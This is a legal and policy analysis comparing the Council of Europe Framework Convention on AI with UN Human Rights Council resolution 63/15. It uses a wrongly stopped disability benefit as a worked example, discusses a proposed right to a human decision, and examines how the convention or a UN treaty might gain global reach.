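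In 2019 Alston, by then the UN's independent expert on extreme poverty, addressed AI directly. He warned that the world was "stumbling zombie-like into a digital welfare dystopia", as Langford (2020) recounts in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*. He proposed a proper legal basis for the new digital welfare systems, fair eligibility rules, limits on surveillance and services for people who are not online. Langford calls this a classic human rights approach, and it relied heavily on the existing right to social security.

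### A benefit claim decided by software

Suppose a state that is party to both Covenants stops a woman's disability benefit because its software has classified her as fit for work.

Existing treaties already give her several rights to rely on. The economic and social Covenant recognises her right to social security and forbids discrimination in how the state provides it. Under the civil and political Covenant, she can object if the agency interfered arbitrarily with her privacy to build its profile of her. If her case reaches a court, she is entitled to a fair hearing and a reasoned judgment, and if the state has violated her rights under that Covenant, it owes her an effective remedy. These are the rights that matter when software makes mistakes, as it has on a large scale. Langford cites half a million flawed debt notices that Australia issued automatically to people on benefits, and 1,132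 eligibility errors in Ontario that affected payments worth 101 million US dollars. People can contest a bill for money they do not owe without having a right to a human decision.

Suppose the software was accurate, treated her like everyone else and gave clear reasons, but she still wants a person to decide. The Covenants give her very little support. Shany finds only indirect support in existing law, mainly in the guarantees for legal proceedings, and notes that lawyers have not so far read the ban on inhuman treatment as a right to be treated by humans. Shany accepted in 2023 that recognising a right to a human decision would mean creating a "brand new human right".

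The new right would let her object even though the software made no mistake. It is based on dignity, the idea that a person should not have her life decided by something that handles her only as data. Shany's version covers decisions with serious consequences, such as those on welfare, immigration, jobs, credit and medical treatment. It also covers recommendations that officials routinely follow, so the agency could not avoid it by having a clerk click "approve". Parking tickets and tax calculations could stay automated, particularly if people can appeal.

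How much this adds depends on what the right lets her demand. The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a rule that excludes machines from certain decisions. Shany starts from the view that people should be able to opt out or challenge the decision, but he would also accept effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to a person with real power to reconsider. If the woman gets only an appeal, she has roughly what the High Commissioner's office already recommends on the basis of existing law. The new right would give her claim a stronger legal basis, and would help more against a bank or an employer, but it would not greatly change her position. An opt-out would give her considerably more, and would require the agency to keep enough trained staff for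 everyone who refused the software.

A right to a human decision might not lead to better decisions. Langford points out that human decision-making is also a "black box", with its own bias, laziness and error, and argues for reducing the danger whether it comes from a person or a machine. Norway was using fully automated decisions to calculate housing benefits as early as 1972, with no obvious harm to anyone's dignity. *The right to human decision* also notes that the line between human and machine decisions is blurring as people and AI increasingly make decisions together.

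The other half of Shany's proposal, a right to human-to-human interaction, is even newer. It would cover dealings between teachers and students or doctors and patients, where there may be no decision to appeal. The Covenants offer almost no protection here, so this right would add the most, but Alston's worry also applies most strongly to it. Many people would rather talk to a person than a machine, and Shany conceded in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that not every preference deserves to be a right.

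The right to a human decision has wider political support. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some form of it. The White House has since abandoned its 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, which included an opt-out. The laws and guidelines differ on which decisions they cover and how much a human must do. In 2023, Shany suggested that the Human Rights Council or the General Assembly could speed matters up by formally acknowledging the right and specifying its contents. In resolution 63/15, the Council asked for "meaningful human oversight" but did not formally acknowledge the right or specify its contents.

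## What the Council of Europe's AI convention requires, and how the resolution compares

States have already written one binding treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states that is separate from both the European Union and the UN Human Rights Council, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty, which also covers democracy and the rule of law, is a framework convention, meaning that it sets general rules and leaves room for more detailed agreements later. It will bind the states that ratify it only once enough have done so, and by late October 2026 too few had ratified it.

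### How states negotiated it

One committee began studying in 2019 whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a second took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate it, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). The Committee of Ministers, where member governments make decisions, adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the ministers had asked for a text "conducive to innovation" and composed in particular of "general common principles". Some of the vagueness that critics later complained about therefore came from the negotiators' instructions. The ministers also opened the talks to outsiders, and the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See took part, along with the European Union and 68 observers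 from civil society and industry. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this setting affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies.

The negotiators sided with the lawyers who think existing rights are enough to deal with AI. According to the explanatory report, no provision is intended to create new human rights or new human rights obligations. Yet the drafters also refer to "specific new obligations" in the article on remedies. The two statements are compatible if the convention adds some procedures for protecting existing rights. For example, the 1966 Covenant on civil and political rights includes the right to an effective remedy but does not mention keeping records on an AI system so that people can use that right.

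(The explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a government is free to disagree with it. It is still the best guide to what the drafters meant.)

### Who has signed and ratified

The AI convention had 21 signatories in late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. The others are the European Union and five non-member states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Albania was the most recent to sign, on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

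Only the European Union has ratified the convention. The European Commission proposed ratification in June 2025 (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265*, 2025). The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

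Under article 30, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the required four had ratified before the end of December 2026, it would have been in force on 1 April 2027.

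This threshold is low compared with the 35 parties that the Covenant on civil and political rights needed. The EU has already ratified the AI convention, so it would enter into force if Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have signed it, also ratified. It would then bind the EU and these four very small countries. The United States, Japan and the United Kingdom would still have only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

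No EU member state has signed the convention separately. When the EU ratified it, the EU declared that it would apply throughout EU territory as far as the EU's powers extend. None of the eight states that wrote resolution 63/15 has signed the convention either, although two, Austria and Greece, belong to the EU. So far, rather different groups of governments support the two texts.

### What the treaty covers

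The convention applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, at every stage from design to retirement. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The explanatory report contrasts these with simpler software that only executes rules written by people. Norway's automated housing benefits system of 1972 would presumably fall outside the definition, although an error in such software can cost a tenant as much as an error in an AI system.

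The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, so a ministry cannot avoid its obligations by hiring a contractor to run its software.

Article 3 requires each state to "address risks and impacts" from everything else that private companies do with AI. When it signs or ratifies the treaty, the state must declare how it will do this, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, the measures need not include new legislation and can be administrative or even voluntary.

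The Treaty Database contains only three declarations about companies. Norway chose to apply the treaty's obligations to them, Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The other 18 signatories don't have to make a declaration until they ratify.

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application, and the treaty is in force for both Norway and Ukraine. Norway must apply the treaty's provisions on remedies to the bank. Ukraine may use another measure, perhaps a code of conduct for lenders, as long as it is consistent with the treaty's purpose. The Ukrainian customer may be just as well protected, but the treaty does not guarantee it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, called for the treaty to cover the private sector fully, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention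 on Artificial Intelligence*. The drafters only expected states that take the looser option to develop their approach over time.

### Security, defence and research

A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether its own agencies or private contractors carry them out. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and the government will usually be the one to say whether it is. For example, the convention applies when police use face recognition to look for a burglar, but a state need not apply it when they use the same cameras to look for a foreign agent.

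The treaty does not cover national defence. The drafters took the exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of all the organisation's work, so it is weak evidence of their views on military AI. But it leaves a large gap. On 13 November 2026, the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *AI in conflict* (2026) warned of algorithms that turn the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets", and called for the disarmament of AI. The Commissioner will have to look to other law for this, such as the law of armed conflict.

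Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. For example, the treaty doesn't cover training a system to assess benefit claims, but it would probably cover a trial on real claimants.

### The principles

Articles 7 to 13 contain the principles that states must put into practice. States must take measures to:

- respect human dignity and individual autonomy
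- ensure adequate transparency and oversight, including ways to identify content that AI has generated
- ensure accountability for harm
- respect equality and the ban on discrimination
- protect privacy and personal data
- promote the reliability of AI systems.

The last principle is safe innovation, meaning controlled environments in which developers can test systems under official supervision.

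The convention's wording varies in strength. Each state "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" transparency and accountability. It must take measures on reliability "as appropriate", and it "is called upon to enable, as appropriate," test environments for safe innovation. The Human Rights Council also uses "calls upon" to address states in resolution 63/15, so the article on safe innovation is about as firm as a UN recommendation, even though the treaty is binding.

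The phrase "adopt or maintain" gives governments freedom in how they comply. A state that already has good laws on discrimination and data protection can keep them. According to the explanatory report, a state may also use guidance, circulars and other measures that are not legally binding where it considers them appropriate, so a government could meet some of its treaty obligations by publishing advice.

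The drafters explained that respect for dignity means, among other things, that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points". Shany wants a right to a human decision for a similar reason, but the treaty contains no such right. The drafters also said that transparency can include explaining why a system reached its result, but only as far as this is technically feasible, and that states must balance transparency against trade secrets, privacy and security. The UN High Commissioner's office made less allowance for trade secrecy in its June 2026 report.

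### Remedies and procedural safeguards

Articles 14 and 15 would probably be the most useful to an individual. Under article 14, a state must ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that authorised bodies and, where appropriate, the people affected receive the relevant information. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

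Article 15 adds that people must have effective procedural safeguards where an AI system significantly affects their rights. The explanatory report gives the example of human review, before or after the decision, by reviewers who should have the necessary competence, training and authority. This is more specific than the "meaningful human oversight" in resolution 63/15.

States must also *seek to ensure* that people know when they are dealing with AI instead of a person. A chatbot on a government website would probably need a notice. Article 15 gives people at most a right to be told, so they cannot use it to insist on dealing with a human.

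These articles require states to provide remedies only "to the extent" that their international obligations already do, and in a way consistent with their domestic legal systems. Each state also decides what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision. If a clerk looks briefly at the software's recommendation and clicks "approve", one country might find that the software substantially informed the decision, while another might treat it as the clerk's own.

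### Managing risk

Under article 16, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they also include testing the system before first use and after major changes, and considering the views of people whose rights are at stake. This is much the same process as human rights due diligence, which the Human Rights Council mentions in the preamble of its resolution, but the treaty makes it an obligation.

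A government could, for example, have a regulator sort systems into risk categories, or have each agency and company assess its own. The measures should reflect how severe and likely the harm is, so a state can reasonably require more of software that screens asylum claims than of software that books meeting rooms.

The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides both whether a use is incompatible and how to respond. If a government considers scanning every face in a city centre compatible with those standards, Article 16 does not require it to stop, though the right to privacy may still do so.

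### Monitoring without a court

Three arrangements are meant to keep states to their promises. The first is the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of representatives of the governments that have joined. It can discuss problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, but according to the explanatory report, states are expected to take them into account in good faith. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary rather than on a fixed timetable, and must do so if most parties or the Committee of Ministers request it.

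Governments must also report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what they have done. Other governments read these reports, whereas reports under the Covenants go to treaty bodies of independent experts. Diplomats may be more lenient than experts if their own countries have similar problems.

The third arrangement is national oversight under article 26, which requires each state to have one or more bodies that oversee compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources they need. An existing data protection authority or human rights commission could do this, as could a unit inside a government department if it is separate enough from the officials it supervises. This article may matter more than the Conference, because a national regulator can examine a particular agency's software and the Conference probably will not.

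The treaty has no court and no procedure for individual complaints. If two states disagree about what it means, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful method that both accept, which may include asking the Conference to help. The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, applies the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. It can hear a complaint that a government's use of AI violated that convention, but it cannot find a government in breach of the AI convention.

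A state can leave the convention at three months' notice. While it remains a party, it cannot opt out of individual articles, except that federal states may limit what they commit to on behalf of their regions.

### The treaty and the resolution compared

Abbott and colleagues assess international agreements on obligation (whether they are legally binding), precision (how exactly they specify what governments should do) and delegation (how much authority they give third parties to interpret and apply the rules). The AI convention will score high on obligation once it is in force, but it scores fairly low on precision and low on delegation, much like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Resolution 63/15 scores low on all three. The two texts differ most in legal force and rather less in precision.

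| | AI convention | Resolution 63/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on parties once in force; not in force in late October 2026 | None of its own; reaffirms existing law |
| States covered | Those that ratify; 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Recommendations to all states |
| Companies | Fully covered when acting for public authorities; otherwise each state chooses how to address the risks | Due diligence and the UN Guiding Principles, neither of them binding on companies through the resolution |
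| Military use | Defence excluded; national security exempt if the state wishes | May be covered by the reference to international law, in Shany's reading |
| Remedies | Information, a way to contest decisions, a complaint to an authority, procedural safeguards | Promotes "access to effective remedies", without specifying them |
| Monitoring | Reports to other governments, a Conference of the Parties, national oversight bodies; no court | A discussion in June 2027 and a UN report; no monitoring body |
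| Precision | Mostly general principles, with more detail on remedies and risk | Mostly general recommendations and subjects for states to consider |

Although the resolution has no legal force, it is broader than the AI convention in two ways. It is addressed to every government, including those of China and India, which took no part in negotiating the convention. It also touches on military AI, if Shany is right that its reference to international law includes the law of armed conflict.

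### A wrongly stopped benefit

In this version of the earlier example, the agency stops the woman's disability benefit because software has confused her medical records with those of someone with the same name and wrongly classified her as fit for work. Suppose first that she lives in Norway, that Norway has ratified the AI convention, and that the convention is in force.

The agency is a public authority, so the treaty applies to it in full, even if a private supplier runs the software. But if the software only applies fixed rules that officials wrote, it may not be an AI system under the treaty's definition, and she would have to rely on other law. If it does make inferences from data, she must be able to argue that it significantly affects human rights. This should not be difficult, because losing the benefit affects her right to social security, and the drafters put welfare benefits first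 in their list of uses that could lead to widespread violations.

She could then rely on the treaty for several things:

1. Information about the system and how the agency used it, in enough detail for her to contest the decision. This is how she might discover that her records are mixed up with a stranger's.
2. An effective way to complain to a competent authority.
3. Effective procedural safeguards. She can argue that these include review by a trained official with power to reinstate the payment, because that is the drafters' own example, but the treaty's text does not mention human review.
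4. The duty to manage risk. If nobody tested the software for mistaken identity before using it, she can point to that as evidence that Norway's measures are inadequate.

The treaty is addressed to states, and nearly every article requires "each Party" to adopt or maintain measures. Whether she can rely on it directly in a national court depends on her country's constitution. British courts, for example, do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has put it into domestic law. So her protection will in practice come mostly from the national laws and bodies that the treaty obliges her government to have. If those do not protect her, she cannot take a claim under the AI convention to any international court, and would have to frame her case as a violation of the 1950 convention or one of the Covenants.

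She also needs to find out that software was involved, which is harder when the fault is a pattern affecting many people rather than one obvious mix-up. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge" and called for stronger regulation. The duty to document systems should help, but only if the state decides she should see the documents.

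She could not claim anything under resolution 63/15. Her lawyer could quote the preamble on human oversight and effective remedies, which might persuade an already sympathetic judge or official, but the agency could correctly reply that the text is a recommendation. The lawyer would do better to rely on the Covenants that the resolution cites, which do bind Norway.

If she lived in Bangladesh, which led the work on the resolution but has not signed the AI convention, she would have none of the four items above. The resolution would still apply to her government as a recommendation, and ignoring it would be embarrassing because Bangladesh's diplomats wrote much of it. A local organisation could raise her case publicly when the Council discusses AI in June 2027, which would have some value but would not bring her any money.

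In December 2026 the Norwegian claimant was not much better off, because Norway had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it was not in force in any country. Both women would have had to rely on national law and older treaties.

### Binding but vague

The most common criticism of the AI convention is that it binds states without specifying clearly what they must do. In March 2024, near the end of the negotiations, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the treaty's general and largely declarative provisions would weaken legal certainty and lead countries to apply it differently. Its staff had been part of the EU's negotiating delegation. In its *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights organisation Access Now listed the convention among several instruments that were "seemingly grounded in the human rights framework", but warned that efforts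 to govern AI in line with human rights were still under threat.

The critics can point to vague terms in the text. The government whose conduct is in question usually decides what counts as "adequate" transparency, "appropriate" measures and "significant" effects. Governments can also choose how to deal with companies, which makes the problem worse because companies develop most of the leading AI systems.

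According to the explanatory report, the drafters of the Council of Europe's treaty deliberately wrote its principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances change. They also wanted as many states as possible to join, which is why federal states have an exception. Detail could come later, since the preamble provides for "further instruments to address specific issues". The ozone treaties worked this way, with the Montreal Protocol supplying the detail.

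This is a reasonable defence, but so far the evidence for it is mixed. The flexible text attracted signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which a stricter one might not have. But two years after the treaty opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, and the EU had already passed a much more detailed law of its own. Adding detail to the treaty has also been slow to start, because the Conference of the Parties, the obvious place to propose additions, cannot meet until the treaty is in force. Every party will have to accept any amendment, so the drafters intended amendments mainly for small changes and expected larger ones to come in separate protocols.

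Vagueness is also a bigger problem in this treaty than it would be in a national statute or in the European Convention on Human Rights, whose short, general articles the European Court of Human Rights has made precise through decades of judgments. The AI convention has no such court. Unless states agree on a protocol, the convention's meaning will depend on national regulators and judges, and on how willing governments are to criticise one another's reports.

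## How a European treaty could become a global one

The drafters of the AI convention meant it to reach beyond Europe. The preamble calls for a "globally applicable legal framework", and the Council of Europe's then Secretary General called the text a "global treaty" in a statement quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). If enough states on other continents joined, much of the world would have binding AI human rights law without the UN negotiating a treaty. Countries outside Europe have joined two older Council of Europe treaties, on data protection and cybercrime. Both took a long time to spread, and there is now a rival UN treaty on cybercrime.

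### Getting an invitation

The 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations can sign and ratify the AI convention on the same terms as European states. Every other state outside the Council of Europe needs an invitation under article 31, and nobody can issue one until the convention is in force. It was not yet in force in December 2026, so countries such as Brazil and Kenya could not join.

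A January 2025 note from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office explains the procedure:

1. The foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on instructions, writes to the Secretary General and asks to join. The Committee of Ministers could make the first move, but by custom it waits for a letter.
2. The secretariat consults all 46 member states, including those that have not joined the treaty, and any parties from outside the organisation.
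3. A group of diplomats examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers. Two thirds of those voting must be in favour, and they must also be a majority of the whole committee, which means at least 24 governments. Every party to the treaty must agree as well.
4. The invited state has five years to deposit its instrument of accession. The treaty binds it after the usual three-month wait.

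The unanimity rule in step 3 gives each party a veto. If the EU and four very small states were the first to ratify, one of those states, such as San Marino, could keep India out. If Israel ratified, it could block Algeria or Kuwait, both of which helped write resolution 63/15.

A new party needs domestic laws or other measures to meet the treaty's duties on companies, remedies and independent oversight. This would take modest effort in a country with a working data protection authority and decent administrative courts. A country without them would probably find the oversight body the hardest part, because that body needs staff who can examine software and whom ministers cannot easily dismiss. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must also help pay for the monitoring.

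### Who could plausibly join

Five of the 11 outside negotiators have already signed. The most obvious candidates to sign next are the other six: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. All but the Holy See already belong to at least one of the two older treaties.

Five African states (Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia) have joined both the Council of Europe's data protection convention and its cybercrime convention, so their governments have twice gone through a procedure similar to the one for joining its AI convention. They are plausible candidates to join, as are Brazil and Chile, which have joined the cybercrime convention. But no African state took part in negotiating the AI convention, and the only Asian participants were Israel and Japan.

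Of the states that wrote resolution 63/15, Austria and Greece could sign the treaty as members of the Council of Europe. Algeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal cannot sign it, so the fact that they haven't is not evidence that they dislike it.

### Convention 108

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981 and took effect in 1985. It requires states to have laws on matters such as the fair collection of personal data and people's access to their own records. For almost three decades after it took effect, all its parties were European.

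Uruguay became the first party from outside Europe in 2013. Mauritius and Senegal followed in 2016, Tunisia in 2017, Cabo Verde and Mexico in 2018, and Argentina and Morocco in 2019. The treaty had 55 parties in 2025, a total unchanged since 2019. They were the Council of Europe's 46 member states, these eight countries, and Russia, which remained a party after the Council expelled it in 2022.

Most of the newcomers had already passed data protection laws influenced by European ones, so joining required few changes. Joining also had a possible economic benefit because, under its data protection regulation, the EU should consider membership of Convention 108 when deciding whether companies may freely send personal data to a country. This probably encouraged countries to join, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Argentina and Uruguay both had the EU's approval before they joined.

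Updating the treaty has also been slow. A 2018 protocol would give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by machine unless their views are considered, which is close to part of what Shany wants. The protocol needed 38 ratifications to take effect without every party's agreement, and in 2025 it still had too few.

### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime spread further. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. Parties must criminalise offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police the power to secure electronic evidence, and help one another with investigations. By 2025 it had about 80 parties, more than 30 of them outside the Council of Europe.

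Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped to draft the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The United States ratified it in 2006, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015, while South Africa signed but had still not ratified it in 2025. Taking part in negotiations, as Argentina and Mexico did for the AI convention, therefore does not guarantee that a state will join, and states that do join can take a decade.

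The treaty spread partly because it gave governments without a cybercrime law a text to copy. The Commonwealth, an association mostly of former British territories, based a model law on it in 2002. The Council of Europe later opened an office in Bucharest that trains police, prosecutors and judges in other countries, largely with EU money. Once a country had the law and the trained officials, joining the treaty took little extra work.

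Joining the convention also gives a country access to help from other members. Suppose a prosecutor in Ghana is investigating a fraud and the emails are on a server in California. Because Ghana joined in 2018, the prosecutor can use a 24-hour contact network to ask the American authorities to have the emails preserved, and then request them under the treaty. A country that only copied the convention's wording into its own law would not get this help.

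### The UN's rival treaty

Some governments objected to joining a treaty they had not written. India stayed out partly for this reason. Brazil made the same complaint for years but joined in 2022, so the objection does not always keep a country out permanently.

Russia led the campaign for a UN treaty instead, although it had belonged to the Council of Europe throughout the drafting of the first one. Russia, at least, objected to the treaty's contents rather than to being excluded. One provision lets police in one country obtain data stored in another with the consent of a person entitled to disclose it, which Russia considered a breach of sovereignty.

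In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start drafting a cybercrime treaty. It adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote on 24 December 2024. The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, and more than 60 states signed it there. China, Russia and the EU were among the signatories, but the United States was not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

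The UN negotiators took many of the offences and police powers from the Budapest Convention, sometimes nearly word for word. Governments kept joining the older treaty during the rival negotiations, and it grew from about 65 parties in early 2020 to about 80 in 2025. Some may have joined because they did not want to wait for the UN treaty.

### What a government would gain from the AI convention

A government that joins the AI convention gets much less in return. Police do not need the treaty to obtain evidence, and companies do not need it to move data. The EU has a large market to offer, but a Kenyan firm that sells an AI system there must comply with the EU's AI Act, including all of its tests, whether or not Kenya has joined the convention.

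Article 25 encourages parties to help other states act consistently with the treaty and join it. This help could become useful technical assistance, but the treaty provides no money for it. The article also calls for parties to share information about AI's risks and benefits, including what they learn from research. It encourages them to include states that haven't joined in these exchanges, which is generous but removes a reason to join.

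Any government can also use the Council of Europe's method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, known as HUDERIA, without ratifying anything. One of the Council's committees adopted it in November 2024. HUDERIA may well spread the convention's ideas faster than countries join the convention, much as the Commonwealth's model law did for cybercrime. However, a ministry that follows HUDERIA voluntarily can stop at any time.

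The remaining reasons to join are reputation, a seat at the Conference of the Parties and whatever help the richer parties choose to give. These might be enough for Uruguay or Costa Rica, whose governments like to support human rights treaties early, but they seem unlikely to persuade a government that expects the treaty to cause it trouble.

States could use a later protocol to strengthen the incentive to join. For example, regulators in member countries could share test results and confidential reports of AI failures with each other. A regulator with ten employees could then learn about faults it could not have found alone, but only if its country joined.

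### Living under other people's rules

Resentment could be a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for data protection. A state invited to join must accept the text as it stands. Any party may propose an amendment, but the Committee of Ministers, made up only of European governments, must approve it before the parties can accept it. If the committee broke off relations with an outside party over serious human rights violations, that party could also face restrictions on its participation in the Conference.

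The language of the treaty doesn't help. In the preamble, the Council of Europe's drafters hope to extend cooperation to other states "that share the same values". A diplomat in Nairobi or Jakarta could reasonably ask who decides whether their country qualifies. (Under article 31, the answer is the existing parties.)

The convention's defenders can point out that outsiders took part in the negotiations and that the text leaves governments plenty of freedom in how they comply. This is a good answer for Peru, which took part, but a poor one for Nigeria, which did not, because freedom in how to comply does not give Nigeria a vote on the text.

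### Would a universal treaty protect people less?

The obvious alternative is a UN treaty that every state can help write and can join without an invitation. Human rights organisations are wary of this because of the UN convention against cybercrime. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warned that the convention could help repressive governments pursue their critics abroad. It requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government can make criticism of its president meet that definition by raising the maximum sentence.

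Supporters of the UN treaty point out that it forbids states to interpret it as permitting the suppression of human rights and requires surveillance powers to be proportionate. A state may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Iran tried to remove some of these safeguards near the end of the negotiations but lost the votes. Supporters also say that poorer countries need help with cybercrime most and should not have to depend on an invitation from the Council of Europe to get it.

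Critics of the UN treaty sometimes overlook that the Budapest Convention lets states request electronic evidence of any criminal offence, however minor, so on paper the UN treaty is narrower. The greater danger is who can make requests, because any state can join the UN treaty, and its safeguards depend heavily on each party's national law and existing human rights obligations. China, for example, has signed the Covenant on civil and political rights but never ratified it. Although the Budapest Convention has an invitation procedure, its members include Azerbaijan and Türkiye, so limiting who can join does not guarantee that members respect human rights.

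An AI treaty would raise a different problem, because it would be meant to restrain governments rather than help them obtain evidence. A weak one would mostly fail to protect people, but it could also do harm if governments used it to justify weaker national laws or staying out of the stricter convention.

The AI convention is already vague about companies and has no bans, so a UN version would have little to dilute on those points, but it could weaken other provisions more. Article 5 requires measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine judicial independence, the separation of powers or fair access to public debate. The preamble opposes the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship, and article 26 requires independent oversight. Governments that censor the internet and control their courts would probably try to remove or soften all these provisions, and they would have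 a good chance of succeeding in a negotiation that seeks consensus.

### Where resolution 63/15 fits

The principles in resolution 63/15, such as transparency and effective remedies, are close to those of the AI convention. A foreign ministry considering the convention could tell a sceptical parliament that the country has already accepted most of these ideas at the UN. The resolution probably does no more than this to help the convention become global.

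The Institute for Ethics in AI published Shany's list of the texts and institutions that the resolution's preamble cites. The list includes no Council of Europe treaty, but it does include the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, a UN forum that first met in 2026. The preamble's emphasis on developing countries' participation is also hard to reconcile with a European treaty that most of them had no part in writing and cannot yet join.

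For now, the competition comes more from the General Assembly than from the Human Rights Council. In November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. This was apparently the Russian draft, reported by the legal news agency RAPSI, that supports the Global Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel on AI. The result is similar to the 79 to 60 vote that began the cybercrime negotiations in 2019, but that vote was to draft a treaty, whereas the 2026 draft backs a forum and a panel of experts.

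The AI convention is also more vulnerable to a competing UN treaty than the Budapest Convention was. When the Assembly voted for a UN cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention had been in force for 15 years, and dozens of governments had a working system to defend. If a campaign for a UN treaty on AI began in 2027, the AI convention might have only a handful of parties. Four more ratifications would therefore help this route more than any wording in resolution 63/15, because without them the Committee of Ministers cannot invite other countries to join.

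## How UN declarations become treaties

States could avoid the problem of invitations by negotiating an AI treaty at the United Nations. UN members have turned non-binding human rights texts into treaties several times, most famously when they turned the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights into the two Covenants. The UN Charter does not set a procedure for this, but most of the successful cases followed much the same sequence.

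### The steps, and who can stop them

1. Governments adopt a resolution or declaration. In the Human Rights Council this takes a simple majority of the members voting, so one opponent cannot block it. Sponsors who expect to lose usually withdraw the text first.
2. Experts study whether existing law leaves gaps. The Council or the General Assembly orders the study from a single expert, a committee or the High Commissioner's office. Opponents seldom need to end the process here, because they can simply ask for more study.
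3. The Council or the Assembly gives a group of states a drafting mandate. A majority can refuse, but again no state has a veto.
4. The group negotiates a text. Any UN member may take part, and such groups usually try to reach consensus, so a few stubborn delegations can hold up the work for years. Powerful governments can also stay away and leave the others to finish a treaty that matters less.
5. The Assembly adopts the text, normally after the Council has approved it. A majority can amend, postpone or reject it.
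6. States ratify the treaty. Each government decides only for itself, often with its parliament's approval.
7. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it. Nobody can forbid this, but it may take a long time. The UN's 1990 treaty on migrant workers needed only 20 parties and did not get them until 2003.

States can combine steps or skip them. In December 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for work on a draft convention. It adopted the Genocide Convention two years later.

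The debate usually changes most when a group receives a mandate to draft the treaty. Diplomats then move from arguing about whether there should be a treaty to arguing about its wording, and a government that boycotts the meetings gives up its influence over the result.

### Three declarations that led to treaties

| Subject | Declaration | Treaty adopted | Treaty in force | From declaration to adoption | From adoption to force |
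|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights in general (Universal Declaration and the two Covenants) | December 1948 | December 1966 | January and March 1976 | 18 years | Just over 9 years |
| Torture | December 1975 | December 1984 | June 1987 | 9 years | 2½ years |
| Enforced disappearance | December 1992 | December 2006 | December 2010 | 14 years | 4 years |

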